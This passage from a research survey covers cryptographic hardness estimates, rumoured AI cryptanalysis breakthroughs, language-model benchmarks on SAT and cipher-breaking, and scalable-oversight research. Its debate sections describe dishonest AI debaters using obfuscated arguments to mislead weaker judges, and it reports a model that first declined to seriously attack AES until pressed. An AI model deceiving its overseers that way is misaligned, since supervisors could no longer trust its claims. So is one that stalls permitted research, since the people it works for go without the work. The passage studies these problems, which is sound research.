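| LEA, 13 rounds | 2^86 | at most 2^47 | at least 39 | Better algorithm |
| LCS35, speed in 2017 | 56,000 squarings a second | 750,000 | 4 | Hardware and software |
| RSA record, 2010 forecast | 2^10 times RSA-768 by 2020 | 2^5 times by 2026 | −5 | Budgets did not grow |

Hardware and software produced only small errors. Every error above 10 bits came from a better algorithm, a broken scheme or a faulty generator.

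### Do old problems drift while new ones collapse?

The table seems to show that estimates for old, heavily studied problems change by a few bits, while estimates for new problems with extra structure can prove far too high. Since 1978, estimates for factoring have mostly changed gradually, and the best attack on full MD5 preimages is less than 5 bits better than trial and error. Knapsacks, Rainbow and SIKE were all broken by attacks on something their designers had added to make a trapdoor, shorten keys or let two people agree on a secret.

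Age alone is a poor guide, however. People had studied factoring for centuries before 1977, but few had worked on fast methods for large numbers until factoring became important to encryption. Rainbow was 17 years old when it was broken, but for most of that time it had attracted far less attention than RSA.

Extra structure can't explain everything either. LEA has no trapdoor, and its designers, like those of hash functions, tried to leave no pattern that an attacker could use. Anthropic also reported a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, a cipher from 1998. Earlier attacks needed more than 2^70 pairs of messages and 2^90 decryptions. The same model improved attacks on 7-round AES by a factor of only 200 to 800 (8 to 10 bits), and on the hash function SHA-1 by less than a factor of 10.

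AES has received more scrutiny than almost any other cipher. The difference in results suggests that how much skilled effort has gone into attacking a problem predicts future errors in estimates of its difficulty better than the problem's age does. But these are only a handful of results from one project, and weakened ciphers with different numbers of rounds are not equally difficult to begin with.

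*Selection* also makes the rule look stronger than it is. If Shamir had found an attack on RSA in 1982 instead of one on knapsacks, people would now call RSA a new scheme that collapsed and knapsacks an old problem that drifts. A problem becomes old and heavily studied only by surviving, so the survivors' past stability partly reflects how we pick them.

Famous failures make published estimates look less reliable than they are, because schemes that keep their estimated security get little attention. A fairer count starts with a list made before the outcome was known. Fifteen schemes reached the third round of NIST's contest in 2020, and within two years researchers had broken Rainbow and SIKE and severely weakened a third, GeMSS. One in five is a high failure rate for schemes that had already passed two rounds of expert review, but it is much lower than the famous cases alone would suggest.

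A reputation for difficulty can also discourage people from attempting a problem. Claude at first would not work seriously on AES and reported that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence". It found the new attack after the researcher repeatedly told it to keep looking for new ideas. Some problems may appear stable because capable solvers have declined to attempt them.

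A margin of 10 or 20 bits would have covered the gradual improvements in the table, but no sensible margin would have covered the attacks on Rainbow and SIKE. This is another reason to prefer test problems without added structure.

### What an estimate leaves out

A security level describes the best *published* attack, but someone may be keeping a better one secret. This happened with differential cryptanalysis, which attacks ciphers by comparing how they scramble slightly different messages. Eli Biham and Shamir published it around 1990. Don Coppersmith, who had helped design the US encryption standard DES at IBM, later confirmed that the design team had known the method in 1974 and kept quiet after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA). For about 16 years, published estimates for other ciphers did not account for an attack that a few people could already use.

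AI companies may now be in a similar position. Speculation that they had a fast factoring method spread online from October 2026. The rumour had no named source, according to America 2.0's *RSA Encryption* (2026), a page that tracks it. The best-known person to spread it was the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote on 25 November that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that the companies were holding back major cryptographic results. He was much less confident about what those results were. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation that day of a polynomial-time factoring method.

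Two days later, in *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) reported having specific information about a theoretical result that would not endanger any system in use. The result turned out to be the quantum algorithm for module lattices. Aaronson had heard only rumours of more dangerous attacks, but took them seriously because earlier rumours of mathematical breakthroughs had proved correct. On 30 November Aaronson repeated that it was impossible to trace where the rumours came from.

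### What governments have confirmed

The NSA and two other US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Their statement does not name any algorithm.

The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms other than the lattice systems in Anthropic's papers. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels.

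Outsiders have tried to identify the affected systems from the NSA's advice. Valsorda notes that the advice tells organizations to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, which implicitly points to the widely used 256-bit curves. It does not single out RSA. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap and does not describe any of the listed algorithms as broken or weakened. Soghoian adds that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from an unnamed source that the 256-bit curve P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which may mean merely that it is weaker than people had believed. But Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

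Elliptic curves also provide problems with planted answers. The maker picks a secret whole number k, adds a public point to itself k times and publishes the result, and the solver must find k. On a 256-bit curve, the best published general method takes about 2^128 additions, which corresponds to 128 bits of security. In *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, Cook (2026) reports speculation that a new algorithm lowers the security of an N-bit curve from N/2 bits to N/3. That would leave a 256-bit curve with about 85 bits, and Cook's rough estimates of the energy cost of an attack range from $10 million to $1 billion.

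| Claim | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI companies have found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use | Confirmed by the US and UK governments |
| The findings are separate from Anthropic's published lattice papers | Confirmed by the UK government |
| OpenAI and Anthropic both made such findings | Press reports |
| The findings weaken 256-bit elliptic curves | Inference from official advice, and one unnamed source |
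| Those curves now have about 85 bits of security | Rumour |
| Someone has a fast method for factoring | Rumour |

*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites the press reports. If the 85-bit rumour is true, it is the clearest exception to the rule about old problems. Cryptographers have studied elliptic curves since 1985, and the best published attack on well-chosen curves has hardly improved since. The error would be 43 bits, larger than for HAWK-256.

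A company with a practical factoring method could publish the factors of the 2,048-bit challenge number, which would prove it had the method without revealing how it works. Nobody has done so, but a company that wanted to avoid alarm would have good reason not to. Companies may also have stopped looking. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, and that factoring was among the fields he warned about. If other companies do the same, the absence of published attacks will be weaker evidence that these problems are hard, because the most capable solvers will not have tried them or will not have reported what they found.

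## How do language models fare on these problems, and do easy ones teach hard ones?

Language models still make mistakes on formulas that a standard solver solves in a fraction of a second, yet some can break real encryption schemes when allowed to write and run code. Training on small problems has helped them with somewhat larger problems of the same kind, but much less with the same problems in a different format.

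Most tests on formulas forbid tools. A model that could run programs would pass the formula to a solver, so these tests measure how well a model can search for a solution in writing.

### Scores on logical formulas

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) turned random 3-SAT formulas into puzzles about choosing dishes that satisfy every diner. The model had to give a valid choice or report that none existed. Near the threshold of 4.27 clauses per variable, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each scored around 10%. The formulas had at most ten variables, so a program could have tried every assignment (at most 1,024) almost instantly.

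DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, did better on formulas near the threshold than the other models did on easy ones. It searched much like a systematic solver, backtracking after contradictions. When it failed, it had usually skipped steps, for instance by stopping before it had explored every branch or by checking only 47 of 48 clauses.

The best model on the SATBench puzzles of Wei and colleagues, o4-mini, correctly judged whether a puzzle was satisfiable 89.4% of the time. It scored 78.0% on puzzles with 31 to 50 conditions and 65.0% on the unsatisfiable ones among them, where guessing would give 50%. In a separate check of the reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly identified 83.0% of satisfiable puzzles but supported that answer with a valid assignment for only 46.1%.

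*SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on several tasks using formulas with 3 to 16 variables. The best model, o3-mini, found a satisfying assignment in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on how the question was written. It found a minimal contradiction, a set of clauses that conflict but would stop conflicting if any one were removed, in only 9% to 19% of cases.

Companies have since replaced all these models, and newer ones score higher but still unevenly. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Pro solved every formula up to the sixth difficulty level, while most other models began to fail at the third. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested twelve models, including GPT-5, and found their abilities very limited above 25 variables.

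*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) reports the newest scores, from October 2026. It pairs NP-complete problems, which are as hard as any in NP in the worst case, with related problems solvable in polynomial time. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.4% of the NP-complete problems and 94.4% of the others. All twelve models averaged 35.4% and 63.8%, respectively.

### Is what is hard for solvers hard for models?

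That gap suggests that problems that are hard for solvers are also hard for models. Zhao and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the number of decisions a solver needed rose from a few to about a thousand. But the formulas that needed more decisions were usually longer too, so accuracy may have fallen just because models handle long inputs poorly.

Studies disagree about how models perform near the threshold, where solvers work hardest. Hazra and colleagues found that the accuracy of the models they tested dipped there. Zhang and colleagues found no such pattern in formulas with 75 variables, because many models answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the formula. That answer is nearly always right at low density and nearly always wrong at high density, so scores can change with density even if the model does no search.

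Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, compared formulas that have nearly the same density but need different amounts of search. Each formula describes a network in which every link is a variable with the value 0 or 1. The formula specifies whether the links at each point must add up to an even or an odd number, and it specifies odd for an odd number of points. The totals at all the points must therefore sum to an odd number. But this sum counts each link twice, so it must also be even, and the formula has no solution.

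If the network is shaped like a ladder, a solver can find a short proof of this. If it is random, with three links at each point, the proof almost always has to be exponentially long, at least for solvers that reason clause by clause. With about 60 variables, the solver Glucose reached a median of 117 dead ends on ladders and 5,550 on random networks. Verma also included dense random formulas, which were easier for Glucose than either kind of network. The table shows how often each model correctly answered "unsatisfiable".

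| Formulas | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random networks (most search) | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladders | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Dense random formulas (least search) | 27% | 0% | 2% |

Two models did better on ladders than on random networks and one did much worse, so a formula's difficulty for the solver did not predict the models' errors. However, the formulas had only 12 to 30 variables, because the models scored too poorly on larger ones. At those sizes, Glucose reached only about 3.5 times as many dead ends on random networks as on ladders. The experiment therefore does not rule out that a 50-fold difference would affect the models' errors, and stronger models may behave differently.

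Changes that don't affect a formula's logic can affect accuracy more. One classic unsatisfiable formula encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only n holes. Llama 3.3 classified five such formulas correctly. After Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, its accuracy fell to 7%, although the shortest proof was still the same length. Llama 4 was nearly always wrong on both versions.

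Formulas that are easy for a solver can still be hard for a language model. Es-sebbani and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on 2-SAT formulas, which have two literals per clause and can always be solved in time proportional to their length. With 50 clauses, the model gave a valid assignment for 98% of formulas in one family and 8% in another. In the easier family, pairs of clauses such as "x or a" and "x or not a" directly force each planted value. In the harder one, most variables must have the same value as some other variable or the opposite value, so the model has to carry its choices through the whole formula.

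A solver's running time therefore doesn't reliably predict which small formulas a model will get wrong. The models' errors also depend on a formula's wording and length, and on the kind of bookkeeping it requires. On problems too large for any known method, the amount of computation the search requires limits both models and solvers.

### Breaking encryption schemes

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) lets models use code. It has 191 tasks, most of them schemes that competed to become US standards. Researchers had already published practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. For nearly all the other 142, no practical attack was known, so the benchmark also includes three weakened versions of each.

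The model receives the scheme's source code and writes an attack program, which then plays a game against a separate program that holds any secrets. In some games the answer is planted, such as a freshly generated key that the attack must recover. In a game to find two messages with the same hash, nobody knows an answer beforehand, but a program can easily check one. If a guess would win half the time, the attack must win at least 17 times out of 20, which pure guessing would achieve about once in 800 attempts.

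Five models each had two hours and two attempts per task. Fluri and colleagues reran the strongest one with sixteen hours. The table shows the share of schemes each model broke.

| Model | Practical attack known | Weakened, easy | Weakened, medium | Weakened, hard | No practical attack known, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, 16 hours | 95.9% | 48.6% | 30.7% | 22.5% | 15.6% |
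| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |

The last column overstates the models' success against the designs themselves. In the two-hour runs, the five models together broke 14 schemes at full strength. Ten of those attacks exploited bugs in the published code, two exploited gaps in the specification, and only two exploited flaws in the design. One of these last two attacks recovered the whole 128-bit key of a scheme called SpoC from two queries, and two models found it independently.

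Some successes on weakened schemes were also shortcuts. Fluri and colleagues used a model to help shrink the schemes, and this sometimes introduced an unrelated flaw. One reduced hash function, for example, ignored the last part of every message. Each model had eight or nine successes that relied on such flaws.

Memorization is harder to rule out, because the known attacks are public. As a check, the benchmark includes AIMer, a signature scheme for which researchers published an efficient attack in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The published attack recovers a secret from as few as 11 outputs computed from that secret. Two models worked out a simpler attack of their own that recovered the secret from 25 outputs, but no model succeeded with 15 or 11.

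When the models failed, they had usually found the right weakness but had not turned it into a working program. Often they handed the problem to a general-purpose solver that did not finish. On schemes without a known practical attack, Claude Mythos 5 solved 57 tasks in sixteen-hour runs that it had failed in two-hour runs. In about 49 of them, it had located the weakness during the two-hour run. It also broke the elliptic-curve scheme SIKE after 8.9 hours.

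These models are no longer the newest either. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked the work.

### A model that would not try

A model can also fail because it expects to, as Claude Mythos Preview nearly did when attacking shortened versions of the cipher AES. It called the task impossible and suggested another target, and an Anthropic researcher replied that models tend to think this and so don't try. Claude then rewrote its working instructions to look for new ideas, and soon found some that helped against a six-round version.

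The researcher next asked for an attack on seven rounds and sent only three substantive messages over the following days, telling Claude to stop looking for easy attacks, not to switch to another cipher, and to aim for something worth publishing. Claude eventually found a way to avoid guessing one value with 256 possibilities, which is the main reason the new attack is fast. The whole project used about a billion output tokens and cost roughly $100,000.

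A tester who had stopped after the first runs would have concluded that the model couldn't solve the problem. Failing on a famous problem is weak evidence that a model can't solve it unless the tester has pressed the model to keep trying.

### Why a model fails on a larger instance

Suppose a model does try, solves small instances and fails on larger ones. There are three possible reasons:

- It never learned a method. It may have memorized answers or relied on a shortcut that only small instances offer.
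- It learned a method that stops working beyond a certain size, perhaps because it loses track of long calculations.
- It learned a method that works at every size, but larger instances need more computation than it is allowed.

Only the first two are failures of learning. The last can be misleading. Suppose a model has learned the number field sieve perfectly from small examples and writes flawless code that runs as fast as the code that factored RSA-896 in about 30 GPU-years. The table uses the sieve's running-time formula to estimate the model's score under two compute budgets per number.

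| Size of the number | GPU-hours needed | Score with 10 GPU-hours | Score with 1,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | about 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 640 bits | about 110 | 0% | 100% |
| 768 bits | about 6,500 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 bits | about 8 million | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 bits | about 10^16 | 0% | 0% |

The model's score drops from 100% to zero as the numbers get larger, even though it has learned the method equally well for every size. A budget a hundred times larger only moves the drop to larger numbers. A graph of accuracy against size would look the same if the model had learned a faulty method that failed at that point, so falling accuracy alone does not show a failure to generalize.

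A tester can separate the explanations by setting a fixed budget and comparing the model with a reference program:

1. Choose a program that uses a known method, and measure its cost at each size.
2. Give the model the same computing budget for every instance, including any code it runs.
3. Test it on new instances of the sizes it trained on, and on larger ones that the program can finish within the budget.

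If a model fails on new instances of the same size as those it trained on, it probably hasn't learned a method. If it succeeds on those but fails on larger ones that the program can solve, its method either doesn't work at larger sizes or is much less efficient than the program's. Raising the budget helps to distinguish these two cases. If the program can't solve the larger instances either, we can't infer anything from the model's failure about what it learned.

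If a model solves problems by writing out its work, the tester should count the reference method's steps as steps the model would have to write. A search that takes a processor a millisecond may need more text than the model is allowed to produce.

With a planted solution, the maker can also change an instance's length without changing the size of the search. For example, the maker can replace a 40-bit hash secret with an 80-bit one and reveal 40 of the bits. A solver still has 2^40 possibilities to try, so if it solves the original puzzle but not the longer one, the size of the search doesn't explain the failure.

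The failures in the experiments above had different causes. On the harder 2-SAT family, GPT-OSS-120B gave valid assignments for 83% of formulas with 10 clauses but only 8% of those with 50. A few passes through 50 short clauses are enough to solve such a formula, and the model finished its answers, since all its verdicts were correct. Its method evidently did not extend to longer formulas. In CryptanalysisBench, by contrast, many failures disappeared once the model had more time. For 3-SAT, either a faulty method or the limit on written output could explain why accuracy falls as formulas grow.

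### Training on easy problems

Some networks have learned methods that work on problems much larger than those they trained on. Selsam and colleagues trained their network on formulas with at most 40 variables, and it solved some formulas with 200 when they let it run for more rounds. In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), a network trains on formulas with 40 to 200 variables and is then tested on formulas with up to 400. None of the network's parameters depends on the number of variables, so it can run on a formula of any size.

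In 2022 Arpit Bansal, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks to report, at each position in a string of bits, whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. After training on strings of 32 bits, the networks handled strings of 512 bits almost perfectly when given more steps. Earlier versions had reached correct answers but lost them if they ran too long. The new design prevented this by giving the network a fresh copy of the problem at every step and training it not to depend on the step number.

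These networks do only one task. Zhao and colleagues instead trained a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning on formulas with three to eight variables, rewarding it whenever a checker accepted its assignment. Its accuracy rose on a test set of formulas with up to 16 variables, and it wrote longer chains of reasoning. But 60 of the 140 satisfiable formulas in that set were no larger than those used in training, so the average score does not show how far the improvement extends to larger formulas.

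Models trained on formulas in mathematical notation improved little on the same kind of problem when it was written as a story, or even as the compact list of numbers that solvers read. Training on harder tasks helped with easier ones more than the reverse. A model trained to satisfy as many clauses as possible in contradictory formulas also got better at solving satisfiable ones, but training on satisfiable formulas did not help with contradictory ones.

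Hase and colleagues found that on ordinary exam questions, easy training recovered most of the benefit of hard training. In 2024 Zhiqing Sun and colleagues trained a grader using human labels only for competition mathematics problems from the three easiest of five levels. They then used it to choose among a 34-billion-parameter model's answers to problems of all levels, which raised the model's score on a standard test to 52.5%.

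Kordi and colleagues ranked questions by how hard models found them, and saw weaker transfer. Training on either easy or hard questions did not consistently improve performance across the whole range of difficulty. The two results may differ partly because people and models disagree about which questions are hard. If a model already finds many of the "hard" questions easy, its success on them is weak evidence of generalization.

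### What solved examples cannot teach

A model may still need to generalize from easy problems even when a generator can supply millions of hard ones with their answers, because the answers alone may teach it very little.

Anyone can generate solved examples of factoring 1,024-bit semiprimes by multiplying random primes. If a training method could turn these examples into a network that factored new semiprimes, and the whole process ran in polynomial time, anyone could use it to factor other people's keys. So if factoring is hard on average, no such training method exists.

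In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that learning can be infeasible even when a simple, perfect rule exists. This result is stronger than the argument above, in which there may be no efficient rule for the network to learn.

One of their proofs uses RSA. For example, if the public number is 8633, each message x can be encrypted as x^5 modulo 8633, so 2 becomes 32, 3 becomes 243, and 7 becomes 8174. A learner sees many encrypted messages, each labeled by whether the original was odd or even, and must predict the label for new ones.

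Anyone who knows that 8633 is 89 × 97 can work out that raising an encrypted number to the power 5069 recovers the message, so a fixed calculation gives the label. Kearns and Valiant also gave the learner repeated squares of each encrypted number, which reduces the calculation to multiplying some of them together. A logical formula of moderate size can do this and so predict every label correctly.

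The learner can make its own labelled examples by encrypting messages it chooses, so more examples do not help. Cryptographers had already proved that anyone who can predict the label even slightly better than chance can decrypt whole messages. An efficient learner for formulas of this kind would therefore break RSA. This holds whatever form the learner's rule takes, including a neural network.

Like other results based on RSA, this one assumes that RSA is hard and concerns large keys. It also applies only to learning from inputs and labels. A language model is trained on textbooks that explain factoring methods, and it can write a program that uses them without inferring them from examples. The SALSA networks that attacked lattice problems also relied on human-designed lattice reduction.

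Planted examples have a related weakness as training material. The maker of a semiprime never factors it, so the model can be shown the final answer but no worked solution. Worked solutions have to come from running a real solver, which is practical only for instances that existing methods can handle, so only these easier problems can teach a method step by step.

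## Is this the kind of difficulty that oversight faces?

Even if planted answers teach a model little, researchers can use them to study supervision. An experiment on scalable oversight needs tasks that the supervisor cannot do but whose answers the experimenter knows. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes how hard it is to find such tasks. Questions on which people hold strong beliefs, such as polarized political questions, often have no objective answer. A question that does have one is useful only if the judges don't already know it.

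Planted problems meet these needs unusually well. The maker of a 1,024-bit semiprime knows its factors, although nobody has publicly factored a number of that size. The maker can also adjust the difficulty in small steps and create a new problem for every trial.

The gap in ability between solver and supervisor is also real. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that in many earlier experiments on AI debate, the debaters' advantage was that they could read a text hidden from the judge. A supervisor with no factoring method can see everything the solver sees and still can't factor the number.

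There are four objections to treating problems with known answers as models of oversight. The answers are easy to check, a solver often makes no visible progress before finding the answer, cryptographers chose many of the problems because they resist attack, and real tasks often have no single right answer.

### Hiding the checker from the supervisor

People need oversight methods most where they can't check the work, but anyone can check a factorization with one multiplication. An experimenter can address this by withholding the check from the supervisor and using it only for scoring.

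Suppose the supervisor must judge a model's claims about the factors of numbers like 8633. Because 8633 ends in 3, its two prime factors must end either in 1 and 3 or in 7 and 9. For large numbers, no known method can tell which without finding the factors. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Draw two random 30-digit primes whose product ends in 3, record them and publish the product.
2. Let a model factor the product with a standard program, which takes seconds at this size.
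3. Toss a coin to decide whether the model must argue for the right pair of last digits or the wrong one.
4. Show the supervisor the product and the argument, and ask whether the claim is true.
5. Score the verdict against the recorded primes.

A supervisor who guesses is right half the time and would rarely score above 55% over 400 numbers, so even a modest ability to tell true claims from false ones would be detectable.

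The result depends mostly on what the model is allowed to say. If it is allowed to give the factors and the supervisor is allowed to multiply them, the model can prove a claim exactly when the claim is true, so the experiment measures only whether the supervisor does the multiplication.

Limiting the supervisor's arithmetic makes little difference. Suppose the supervisor can't multiply 30-digit numbers but can find remainders on division by a six-digit number. After the model names two 30-digit factors, the supervisor picks a six-digit prime at random and checks that the product of the factors' remainders leaves the same remainder as the published number. If the factors are wrong, their product differs from the published number by a number of at most 60 digits, which at most 11 six-digit primes can divide. There are 68,906 six-digit primes, so a false claim has less than a 1 in 6,000 chance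 of passing. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting a model's claims only through checks of this kind, each with a bounded chance of passing a false claim.

To make the claims hard to judge, the experimenter has to forbid the model from revealing the factors. The experiment can then measure whether supervisors trust a confident model too readily, whether their confidence matches their accuracy, and whether hearing from a second model helps. It can't measure how well they find mistakes in reasoning, because a model that can't reveal the factors can offer little reasoning to examine.

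Computer programs and logic puzzles give a judge more information to use. Elasky and colleagues had a stronger model answer 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles and a weaker model judge whether each answer was correct. The judge saw the problem and the answer, but only the experimenters had the hidden tests or the correct grid. In the baseline, called *consultancy*, the stronger model defended its own answer. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed with the answer and why.

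Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings and had no clear effect in the other two. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. In the three pairings that improved, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of summarizing them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

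So withholding the checker works as an experimental method, but only for tasks that have a checker. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports training on mathematics problems with checkable answers and warns that judges may find persuasive false arguments much harder to recognize in subjective fields. It also notes that the judge and the model it supervised had similar designs and training data, unlike a person and the superhuman system they supervise.

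### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

This research also uses factoring to illustrate how supervision by debate can fail. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. Each can challenge a step in the other's argument, then a step within that step, until the dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8633 is prime. The honest debater can disprove this without finding a factor. If p is an odd prime, 2^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p, but 2^8632 leaves remainder 7020 when divided by 8633. The dishonest debater replies with a two-part argument: 8633 has no factor from 2 to 47, and it has none from 48 to 92.

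One part must be false, and here the honest debater can easily find the factor 89. With the 617-digit challenge number RSA-2048, neither debater could find a factor. The honest debater would have to guess which of the two ranges to challenge, and the dishonest one would split that range in half again. After about 1,000 rounds, the judge would check a single candidate factor. It almost certainly would not divide the number, so the dishonest debater's final claim would be true and the dishonest debater would win.

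Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update*. Both debaters know that the argument has a flaw, but neither knows where. The judge can't reject every such argument, because an honest argument can also be long and depend on every step. If a dishonest opponent said that the honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere, the judge would see much the same exchange.

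Factoring is a clear illustration because the debaters can be certain that a flaw exists while no known method can find it. But Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in a proof of the primality test would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, and that failing to find a mistake is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find a factor.

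They were more worried by what happened when people debated physics questions. For every question they had been studying, a dishonest debater could apparently build an argument whose flaw was hard to locate. The debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, then repeats the process. After ten such steps, a wrong answer rests on about five false subclaims, and the debater doesn't know which they are. Honest arguments were also long. Two already had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater, judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step.

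The judge's task, finding an error in a long argument, is closer to oversight than factoring a number is. Writing out every step for a person to check doesn't work in general. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person can check may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw:

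1. The prover splits a claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the debaters repeat the process.
5. In the last round, a person judges a simple claim. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses if it named the wrong one.

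There are also smaller rewards in earlier rounds for showing that the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent.

Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime and divides the possible factors into four ranges, each equally likely to contain the smaller factor. For each range, the prover makes the subclaim that it contains no factor. The estimator knows that exactly one of these subclaims is false, so it gives each a 75% chance of being true. A prover who doesn't know which range contains the factor can't tell which probability is too high, and gains nothing on average by guessing.

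Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator always exists and needs only moderately more computation than the prover. But the extra computation includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about ten billion for ten, so each step must split a claim into only a few parts.

The protocol also rejects some correct arguments, because an honest prover can win reliably only with a *stable* one. An argument is stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some fairly small ρ. If two-thirds of studies support a drug and the conclusion is that a majority do, ρ is 4. If the conclusion needs all q subclaims to be true, ρ is q, and the debate saves little compared with checking everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept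 the loss of some correct arguments because the protocol can't distinguish correct but unstable arguments from false ones. In July 2026 they corrected the main theorem, which had relied on a faulty definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a simpler protocol, in which the opponent either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims or picks a subclaim to pursue. If a debater says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion when no majority does, at least 17 of the 66 claims must be false, so a random pick from the 66 finds a false claim more than a quarter of the time. If the argument has three levels like this, a single debate has about a 1 in 60 chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom. A few hundred debates would almost certainly expose a false claim, whereas checking everything would mean examining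 970,299 claims.

If the debater says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, one false claim is enough to overturn the conclusion, and the opponent may have to check all 50 papers to find it. The rules therefore let the opponent win by pointing out how sensitive the argument is to a single error.

Under this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for each debater on every question, whatever the other does, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. But Li and colleagues also prove that, for arguments that fail if any one of their many steps fails, no protocol can do substantially better if it uses people only to give verdicts. Such arguments therefore still take a lot of work to verify by debate.

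### Visible progress and selected problems

The second objection is that someone searching for the input that produced a hash learns nothing from a near miss, while research, code review and policy advice produce drafts, partial results and partly correct arguments. A supervisor can use these to redirect the work or stop trusting it before it is finished.

Lattice problems and factoring give some signs of progress, but these are simple measurements that don't require the kind of interpretation a draft does.

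Games with hidden rules are more like research. *DiG-bench* (2026) contains 70 text-based games in which players must experiment to discover the rules. In one, the player submits strings of letters to learn which ones satisfy a secret rule, then has to classify new strings and loses a life for each mistake. In another, one hidden rule is that knaves tell the truth whenever knights outnumber them. A separate test gives a model the rules, to show how much of the difficulty comes from discovering them.

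According to *Schema* (2026), the strongest model in the benchmark's original tests won 71.4% of the games and 40% of those in the two hardest tiers. At least one person had solved every game on the first attempt, so these games test discovery within human ability.

The third objection is that cryptographers keep only the problems that withstand attack, so those problems are unusually resistant to both learning and analysis. Nobody selects research questions this way, and many of them can be solved by analogy or pattern recognition. A model that can't factor RSA-2048 might still do most research tasks well.

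Oversight involves some selection for difficulty too. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training AI systems for human approval concentrates their remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A supervisor may therefore face errors that are much harder to notice than those in a random sample. But this training selects for errors that human reviewers miss, whereas cryptographers choose problems that no known method can solve efficiently. A simple program might easily catch an error that people consistently miss, so the hardness of factoring is a poor guide to how hard such errors are to detect.

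### Planting flaws in realistic material

A compromise is to hide a known flaw or rule in the kind of material that supervisors actually review.

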